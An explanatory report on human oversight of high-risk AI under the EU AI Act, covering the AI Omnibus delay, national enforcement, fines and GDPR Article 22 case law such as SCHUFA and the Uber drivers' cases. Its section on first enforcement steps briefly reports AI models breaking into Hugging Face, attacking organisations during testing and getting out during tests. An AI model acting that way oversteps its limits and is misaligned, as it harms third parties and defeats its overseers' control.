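# Human oversight of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act: what is enforceable and how firms are putting it into practice

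## The AI Act, high-risk systems and the idea of human oversight

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. It bans a few uses of AI, leaves most alone, and sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which include certain tools for hiring, credit scoring and surgery. One of those duties is human oversight. Whoever builds a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively during use, and whoever uses it must appoint competent people to do so. None of the high-risk duties applies yet, because an amending law of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

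### A product-safety law with wider aims

The Act is structured as product-safety law, like the EU's long-standing rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under such laws, a manufacturer must show that a product meets legal requirements before selling it, a step called conformity assessment. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the product. Public bodies called market surveillance authorities check products on sale and can order corrections or withdrawals and impose fines.

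Unlike a law on lifts, the AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The first recital of the AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Act's aims as a working internal market, support for innovation, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Product-safety methods are less well suited to protecting fundamental rights. An engineer can load a lift cable until it snaps and record the load. Statisticians can measure whether a hiring tool favours men over women, but there is no agreed threshold for a fair outcome, let alone for effective supervision of the tool by a recruiter.

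The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet certain conditions. The third covers systems that carry only transparency duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, describes everything else as minimal-to-no risk and unregulated. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter of rules. They matter for human oversight mainly when somebody builds one into a high-risk system.

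### Who has the duties, and for which systems

The Act divides most of the work between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.

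If a software company develops a tool that ranks job applicants and sells it to employers, the company is the provider. A retail chain that buys the tool to fill warehouse jobs is the deployer, and the recruiter it assigns to watch over the rankings is the overseer. One organisation can be both provider and deployer. "Putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, so a chain that built its own ranking tool would have both sets of duties.

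The example resembles one on the European Commission's *Employment* page, which comes from the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. That system compares CVs and data on skills, education and past placements with job descriptions or earlier hiring, and returns scores, a "top 5" list or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters draw up their shortlists from this output and are free to override it. The Commission warns that such a system could rank lower, or exclude, candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities.

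The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes into the high-risk category. The ranking tool enters through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment. The other route is through Annex I, a list of existing EU product laws. This route covers an AI system that is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The usual example is an AI safety component in a device for robot-assisted surgery. Article 6 also exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category, on conditions that depend partly on how much the system influences a decision.

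### Seven linked requirements

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements that a high-risk system itself must meet, and the provider answers for all of them. The European Commission carries the text article by article on its AI Act Service Desk, an official help site. In outline:

- Article 9 requires a risk management system, a continuous process for identifying, evaluating and reducing risks over the system's whole life.
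- Article 10, which the European Parliament and Council amended in 2026, requires training, validation and testing data that meet set quality criteria.
- Article 11, also amended, requires technical documentation that demonstrates the system's compliance with the other requirements.
- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically, in logs.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output, along with instructions for use.
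- Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These requirements depend on one another. The European Commission's *Article 8* page states that providers must take the risk management system into account when meeting all the others, and Article 9 requires providers to consider how the requirements interact when they apply together.

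Suppose the provider's risk analysis finds that the ranking tool may score applicants with long career breaks too low, which would disadvantage women returning from parental leave. Better training data removes part of the problem. The instructions for use state what accuracy to expect and, where appropriate, how the tool performs for particular groups. The recruiter then has to catch the remaining errors. This is roughly the role of oversight under Article 14, which applies in particular to risks that persist despite the other requirements. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures. If they don't mention career breaks, the recruiter has no reason to read those applications with extra care, and oversight will be poor even if the override button works.

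### What harmonised standards do

Article 14 sets no error rate and no minimum time per decision. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Laws of this kind normally omit such details. The European Ombudsman recounts that since 1985 the EU has restricted them to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards.

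Harmonised standards are technical specifications that recognised European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. JTC 21, a joint committee of two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for AI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, has a reference to it published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider whose system follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirement unless they can prove otherwise. The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*.

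Nobody has to use a standard. A provider can satisfy Article 14 by other means, but then has to make the whole case itself.

At present there is no alternative to doing so. Human oversight is one of ten areas for which the Commission has requested standards, and according to the European Parliament note, CEN and CENELEC missed the deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management systems, and the rest were still in development. Providers cannot use a standard from elsewhere either. The European Commission says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, do not match the quality management system the Act requires.

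How the committee words the oversight standard will greatly affect what a provider must show to gain the presumption of conformity. The provider will need measured results if the clauses require them, but a written procedure may be enough to shift the burden of proof if that is all they require.

### Where the idea of human oversight came from

In 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. In Principle's legal analysis, *Human oversight of AI systems*, traces the AI Act's oversight requirement to these guidelines and their principle of respect for human autonomy, the idea that AI should add to people's abilities and leave them in charge. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act proposed making human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The requirement survived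 the negotiations, and lawmakers added an explicit duty on deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act was published on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online's chronology.

Critics of AI regulation object that people can't be expected to properly supervise AI systems that outperform them at some tasks. In Principle takes this objection seriously. The reply is that only people understand the wider setting in which a system works and can recognise the risks that arise there. This seems about half right for the ranking tool. A recruiter can't recompute four hundred scores, but she may well know that the warehouse's last manager avoided hiring anyone over fifty, and that a tool that learned from his decisions will be a bad guide.

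### In the loop, on the loop, and automation bias

The 2019 guidelines distinguish three arrangements by how closely a person takes part. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. The tool ranks the applicants, and nobody receives an invitation or a rejection until the recruiter has decided. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The tool sends out invitations and rejections, and the recruiter watches a dashboard, from which she can stop the tool or reverse a rejection. With a human in command, the most distant arrangement, managers decide whether and when to use the tool and review its overall results, such as the share of women among those it invites, without looking into individual cases.

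None of these terms appears in Article 14. For most systems, the article does not prescribe a particular oversight arrangement, but the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The terms also describe only a person's position in the process, which can be misleading. Suppose 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 applications the tool ranks highest. She is fully in the loop for those 20, but an applicant whom the tool wrongly ranked 250th is rejected with a human's formal approval, even though no human considered the application. The European Commission gives the similar example of a background-check system whose "high risk" flag can exclude candidates before a caseworker reviews the file, although human review is "formally part of the process".

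Even with the 20 applications she does read, the recruiter may fall into automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even against contrary evidence. Article 14 mentions this bias by name, particularly for systems that, like the ranking tool, give people information or recommendations for their decisions. The recruiter shows automation bias if she passes over a CV that plainly meets every requirement of the job because the tool has marked it "low fit". Agreeing with the tool is not in itself a sign of bias, since the score may be right. An observer has to look at what she does when the tool is wrong to tell sensible reliance from over-reliance.

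### Effective oversight and the evidence for it

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". *In Principle* similarly calls for oversight that is "real, not illusory". Compliance work, however, mostly produces documents, some of which the Act itself requires, including the technical documentation, the instructions for use and the logs. These records matter because a market surveillance authority that arrives a year after the retail chain filled its jobs cannot watch the recruiter at work, and would have almost nothing to examine without them.

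The records can be in perfect order even when the oversight fails. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, shows how a legal requirement becomes a checklist. The actions it lists for demonstrating compliance include yes/no items, such as whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are on record. The answer can be yes even if the error rate is high, as long as it is properly recorded. A similar item for human oversight might be whether the employer has named an overseer. The retail chain could tick that item as soon as it appointed a recruiter, even if the recruiter then approved every ranking within four seconds.

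Logs come closer to showing what people do. But *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that current logging usually covers only system events such as inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors. Many consequential failures, it says, occur in the interaction between people and the system, including whether anyone exercised oversight. A log of system events might show that the recruiter confirmed the shortlist at 10:42, but not whether she had spent the previous hour reading applications or had opened none of them.

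## Which rules apply on which date, and who enforces them

No authority can yet enforce Article 14 of the AI Act or Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, including the duty to appoint competent overseers. For now, the retail chain could let its applicant-ranking tool reject people with nobody overseeing it and break neither article. It might still break data protection law, which already restricts some fully automated decisions.

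Chapter III of the Act contains the high-risk rules. Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk, Section 2 sets the requirements for those systems, including Article 14, and Section 3 sets the duties of the organisations involved, including Article 26. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, postponed all three sections. The Commission explained in slides for national officials, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no AI system counts as high-risk until Section 1 applies. The slides described a proposal, but the final law postpones the same sections, so the reasoning still holds.

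The one exception is Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classification. Some provisions elsewhere in the Act, such as Article 86 on explanations of individual decisions, also mention high-risk systems. The Commission considers that these may formally apply already but have no practical effect, because there is nobody for them to bind.

### The timetable

| Date | What starts to apply | Bearing on human oversight |
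|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Scope and definitions; the first prohibited practices; a duty concerning staff's AI literacy, which the Omnibus has since weakened | Slight: overseers are among the staff it covers |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; rules on national authorities and penalties | Member states had to name the bodies that will later enforce Articles 14 and 26 |
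| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; the Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models | None for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; the end of a four-month transition for marking AI-generated content | None |
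| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | Articles 14 and 26 start to bind providers and deployers of these systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Articles 14 and 26 start to bind providers and deployers of these systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Systems otherwise exempt because of their age must comply |

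The start date for Articles 14 and 26 was 2 August 2026 until the Omnibus entered into force, so a compliance checklist from before July 2026 probably gives the old date.

AI in machinery is an exception to the table. The Omnibus moved the EU's machinery regulation to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A maker of factory robots will therefore have oversight duties under machinery law, though the level of protection is supposed to be consistent with the AI Act's.

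### How the delay came about

By autumn 2025, the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the standards supporting the high-risk rules, and many member states had still not designated the authorities required by 2 August 2025.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules and tying their start to its own decision that enough support for compliance was available. That support could be harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules the Commission adopts itself) or Commission guidelines. The rules for Annex III systems would apply six months after the decision, or on 2 December 2027 if the Commission had made no decision by 2 June 2027. For Annex I products, the latest start date would be 2 August 2028.

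National officials asked why the Commission did not just move the dates. The Commission answered that the first timetable had not matched the time implementation took, and that a conditional start would tie the rules to tools that gave companies legal certainty. It also said that the two end dates made the arrangement predictable. But those dates set only the latest possible start, so a company planning its oversight tests in early 2026 could not have known whether it had one year left or nearly two.

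In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to drop the Commission's decision and keep its two backstops as fixed dates. The duties will therefore start on those dates whether the standards are ready in spring 2027 or late again. Recital 40 of the Omnibus only urges the Commission to have supporting measures in place in good time to avoid further delays.

According to the Official Journal, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and the Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

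### Reasons and objections

The legislators explain the delay in the recitals. Recital 2 attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and late national authorities. Recital 40 adds that starting on time would have raised costs more than the original date justified, and that guidance and standards reduce the risk of member states applying the rules differently.

These reasons are stronger for some companies than for others. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those standards or specifications exist, it has to pay for an outside assessment. The maker of the ranking tool does not have this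 problem because it can show compliance without a standard.

The argument from missing standards looks even weaker for deployers. The retail chain can choose a recruiter, train her and give her the authority to overrule the tool without a European standard. But it also needs the provider's instructions for use, and a provider with no duties yet may not have written adequate ones. The deployer's duty therefore still depends indirectly on the standards.

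The plainest objection to the delay is that people lose protection in the meantime. Recital 2 says that the amendments should not reduce the level of protection, but someone who applies for a warehouse job in January 2027 will not benefit from Article 14 or 26. Under the original timetable she would have, at least if the tool was new. The delay also lets companies sell more systems that will stay outside the Act for years, because of the exemption for older systems described below. This seems the more serious objection, since the effect doesn't end in December 2027.

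Since the Omnibus became law, debate has shifted to enforcement. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the Commission's pace and resources. By late November, civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Systems already on the market

Article 111, as amended, exempts operators of high-risk systems placed on the market or put into service before the high-risk rules start, unless the system's design changes significantly from that date on. "Operators" is the Act's collective term for providers, deployers and others in the supply chain, so the exemption covers the employer that uses an old tool as well as the company that made it. The prohibitions in Article 5 still apply, whatever a system's age.

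Article 111 ties the cut-off to the date of application of Chapter III in Article 113, which gives two dates for the postponed sections. The natural reading is that the cut-off is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Before the Omnibus there was a single cut-off of 2 August 2026. The amendment therefore gave makers of hiring tools another 16 months to put exempt systems on the market, and makers of medical devices another two years.

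Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given "type and model" lawfully reached the EU market. If that unit arrived in time, the provider can keep selling the same model after the cut-off without certification or any other new obligation, as long as the design stays the same.

This rule suits lifts and X-ray machines, which come in models and units, but its meaning is much less clear for software that a provider hosts on its own servers and updates every week. Under Article 111, the exemption ends only after a "significant" change, while recital 39 at one point refers to a design that "remains unchanged". The article prevails if the two conflict, so correcting a typo in a menu will not bring a tool under the Act.

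Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. But an exempt system never had a conformity assessment, so there is no list of planned changes to compare with. It is therefore unclear whether retraining a ranking model every quarter on new hiring data would count as a significant change. A provider that wants to rely on the exemption would benefit from keeping a dated record of the system's design at the cut-off.

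### Four cases

Suppose the software company first sells its applicant-ranking tool in June 2027 and doesn't change the design. The retail chain buys it that summer. The tool is a hiring system of the kind listed in Annex III, but Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to it even after 2 December 2027. If a second retailer buys the same version in 2029, recital 39 puts that sale outside the rules too. Both retailers could still be using the tool in 2031 with no duty under the AI Act to appoint an overseer, and job applicants would have no way of telling from the outside.

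Suppose that in March 2028 the company replaces the scoring model with one that also reads cover letters and predicts how long each applicant will stay. That is very probably a significant change. The company must then meet all the provider's duties for the new version, including Article 14 and the conformity assessment, and a retailer that uses it must meet Article 26. If the company had released the same redesign in October 2027, the new version would have been an exempt older system. Providers therefore have a reason to bring major redesigns forward to autumn 2027, even if the products are not ready.

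A public agency must eventually comply even if its system doesn't change. For example, an agency may have used a system to score applications for housing benefit since 2025. Assessing eligibility for essential public benefits is another Annex III use. If the design stays the same, the agency and its provider have until 2 August 2030, the date that Article 111 sets for high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities". If they redesign the system significantly in 2028, they must comply then. If the agency puts a new system into service in January 2028, the rules apply from the first day. Article 111 does not make clear whether the 2030 deadline covers a general-purpose product, such as a ranking tool for any employer, that a city council buys. The council could argue that the provider did not intend it for public authorities in particular, but it would be unwise to count on winning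 that argument.

The high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in a medical device, such as software that marks suspected tumours on scans, if the device needs an outside conformity assessment under medical device law. A device model on sale before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though medical device law applies to it throughout. If public hospitals count as public authorities, an exempt device intended for them would still have to comply by August 2030.

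The oversight requirement for medical devices may also change before it applies. A new paragraph in Article 2 allows limits on specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where existing product law protects people at least as well, and the Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. The Commission could therefore narrow Article 14 for some devices. It could not narrow the hospital's duties as a deployer under Article 26, which the new paragraph does not cover.

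### The national authorities

Market surveillance authorities in the member states will do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can order corrections, impose fines, monitor systems remotely, and examine a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them, and the Commission expects complaints to be an essential part of enforcement. For example, a rejected applicant who suspects that nobody read her application could complain to her country's authority once the duties apply, provided the authority has been set up.

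That condition was far from met in mid-2026. On 17 June, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act country by country, listed nine of the 27 member states as having designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess products. Another 12 had made partial progress. Germany's draft law, for example, still had to pass both chambers of parliament. The other six, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece, had designated neither authority.

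Other counts differ because they measure different things. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found only eight countries on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. In a version of the list with eight entries, the European Commission marks three (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting final adoption. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, recorded 41 market surveillance authorities across 30 European countries in September. Ireland alone has designated 15 existing bodies, so the total is a poor guide to how many countries are ready. Cabas Arráiz also notes that the Commission's lists lag behind national law.

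Denmark shows that designating an authority may mean little in practice. According to the Future of Life Institute, a Danish law has named the Agency for Digital Government as coordinating authority since August 2025. A year later, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., stated that the country had yet to designate a national supervisor and that Danes had no route for complaints. The law is better evidence on the designation, but an authority can exist in law for a year before it starts operating. None of the published counts measures whether an authority has staff who could examine a hiring tool.

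Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights also have a role in enforcement, and every member state has designated some. Under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, they can obtain documents that providers and deployers keep under the Act, but they must request them through the market surveillance authority. In a country with no such authority, an equality body investigating the ranking tool could not make that request and would have to rely on its powers under other laws.

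### What the AI Office supervises

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave it exclusive competence over some systems built on them. The main group is systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying model. Exceptions to this group include AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems of police, border authorities and financial institutions. Another group is AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

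Hiring tools are not among the exceptions. If OpenAI sold an applicant-ranking tool that ran on its own model, the AI Office would check whether the tool met Article 14. If a small software company built the same tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority would check it instead. In both cases the national authority would supervise the retail chain using the tool, because the AI Office's competence covers deployers only when they are also the provider or part of the provider's corporate group. Two regulators could therefore investigate the same failure of oversight, one examining whether the recruiter had a usable way to overrule the scores and the other whether she had the time and training to use it.

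A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will. The office can order access to a system, enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and accept binding commitments from the company instead of issuing a finding against it. A draft regulation on the office's procedures in such cases was open for comment in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responded to it.

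Staffing may be the tighter limit. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In its December 2025 slides, the Commission estimated that the new supervisory role would require 53 full-time posts. It could fill 15 of these from within, leaving 38, which matches the number of additional staff that Fortune (2026) reported in July. The Commission estimated that member states would need 117 posts between them to do the same work.

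### Fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for AI systems in three tiers. The ceiling is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices. It is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those of Article 26. Breaches of Article 14 fall in the same tier because Article 16 obliges providers to make sure their systems comply with it. The ceiling is €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

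The higher of the two figures normally applies, but the lower one applies to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The Omnibus extended this relief to small mid-caps, which are companies somewhat above the SME limits, except in cases of prohibited practices.

Suppose an authority finds in 2029 that the software company sold its redesigned ranking tool with no way for recruiters to disregard a score. If the company had a worldwide turnover of €900 million in the previous year, the maximum fine is 3% of that, or €27 million, because this is more than €15 million. If it is an independent firm with 120 employees and a turnover of €30 million, it counts as an SME, and the maximum is 3% of turnover, or €900,000, because this is less than €15 million.

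Actual fines may be much lower. Member states write their own penalty rules within these limits, and may provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. They also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies so, depending on its country, the benefits agency might face no fine for neglecting Article 26. The AI Office can also impose periodic payments on companies it supervises, of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply with certain orders.

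### The first enforcement steps

The Commission has begun with general-purpose models, over which its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during testing. Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with both companies, according to the Reuters reporter Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post,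 according to the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

In late August the Commission confirmed that it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. Borak (2026) called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. In October it sent more requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented these requests as the law's first real test.

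*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, no formal proceedings had been announced.

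These inquiries concern the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. According to Stanciuc, the suspected failing is in risk assessment during internal research. That fits Article 55, which requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce the dangers they pose. The European Commission says these providers must consider, among other things, a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. Any fine would fall under Article 101, which covers model providers, and not under Article 99.

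*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) discusses incidents in which two companies' models got out during tests. Despite its title, the case does not involve Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents at all, because it exempts research activities. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

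## Human review duties that apply before December 2027

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018, and the AI Omnibus postponed none of it. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. If the retail chain lets its ranking tool reject applicants without human review, it may be breaking the law today, a year before Article 26 of the AI Act starts to apply to it. Fines for breaching Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, a higher ceiling than for most breaches of the AI Act.

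### Decisions a machine takes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. It binds the organisation responsible for the decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act concerns how a provider builds a system. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. The processing need not involve AI, so a simple filter that rejects everyone without a forklift licence also counts as automated processing.

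The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, although the article is worded as a right "not to be subject to" them. The prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

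Human review can therefore happen before or after a decision takes effect. If a person takes a real part beforehand, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Otherwise, the organisation needs one of the exceptions and will usually have to provide a human review afterwards to anyone who asks. Offering an appeal does not make an automated rejection lawful if no exception covers it.

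Regulators read the contract exception narrowly. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a company must be able to show that the processing is necessary, taking into account whether a less privacy-intrusive method would work. But under the final guidelines, from February 2018, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may need a fully automated first sift, because its staff could not practically find the suitable candidates otherwise. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse.

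### Token review and real review

The GDPR does not define "solely", but under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines an employer cannot escape Article 22 by having somebody click "approve" on every output. The Working Party was a group of national data protection authorities, and Privacy International (2017) welcomed the statement in its 2017 draft that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a summary from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, gives the example of employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. For oversight to be meaningful, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The final guidelines add that the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and that the organisation should record in its data protection impact assessment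 how far people take part and at what stage.

The draft also gave the example of a loan decision. If a person decides using a machine-produced profile, the decision is based on profiling but is not solely automated. If an algorithm decides and the bank's system sends out the result without meaningful human input, the decision is solely automated. Privacy International asked the Working Party to strengthen this distinction. The request was reasonable, because a decision is in practice solely automated when the loan officer always follows the profile, even though a person formally makes it.

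The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives more detailed guidance in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which it put out for consultation in March of that year and published in final form on 23 July. The guidance draws on the European guidelines, scientific literature, court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff, and refers to Article 14 of the AI Act for clarification. The authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), mentions the review of online job applications as a typical case.

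The guidance has four chapters, which Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* lists as human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. For the ranking tool, the chain would ask whether the recruiter understands what a score of 62 means and feels free to ignore it (human factors), whether the screen shows her the CV or only a red label (technology and design), how many applications she has to handle in an afternoon (process), and who checks that she ever disagrees with the tool (governance). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors must also consider all relevant factors, beyond those the algorithm used. A recruiter who sees only the tool's inputs and score could not do that, even with more time.

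Neither document is binding law, and the European guidelines set no minimum reading time or override rate. Courts have had to decide on the facts of each case when human involvement is too limited.

### SCHUFA

A German bank refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, relying on a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the details as a trade secret. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against the company, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the Article 22 question to the CJEU.

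In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The judges rejected the argument of SCHUFA, a credit agency, that it only produced the score and the banks made the decisions. A narrower reading would have left a gap in protection, because the bank would have owed OQ an explanation without knowing how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it to her.

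The CJEU's ruling depends on the Wiesbaden court's factual description of how lenders behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the key passage, which says an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", and concludes that even if people took part in the banks' decisions, they were following the scores. But the judges did not examine how any loan officer worked, and they gave no percentage above which reliance becomes "strong". A lender whose staff depart from the score in one case out of five cannot tell from the judgment whether its reliance counts as strong.

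The SCHUFA judgment changed how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the Working Party's first loan example, in which a person decides on the basis of an automated profile. That person's involvement no longer keeps the whole arrangement outside Article 22 if the profile determines the outcome in practice. The rate at which reviewers override the profile is therefore legally relevant, and an organisation with a low rate will need other evidence that its reviewers consider each case.

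According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent OQ's case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows credit scoring based solely on an automated decision.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked much more closely at the reviewers. On 4 April 2023 it gave three linked judgments in cases drivers brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In the case most relevant to human review, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that the drivers could no longer work through the app and lost a significant part of their income. They asked Uber for information about the decisions, and what it had to tell them depended partly on whether the decisions were solely automated.

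Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the fraud signals. The lower court accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers, as Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, quotes the judges' view that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

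Uber lost on the evidence. It could truthfully have said that a human reviewed each deactivation, but the judges wanted to know what the reviewer saw and what she was allowed to do. Useful records for a company that wants to defend its reviews later therefore include the material each reviewer saw, her written authority to overrule the system, some cases in which she did so, and any reply from the person concerned.

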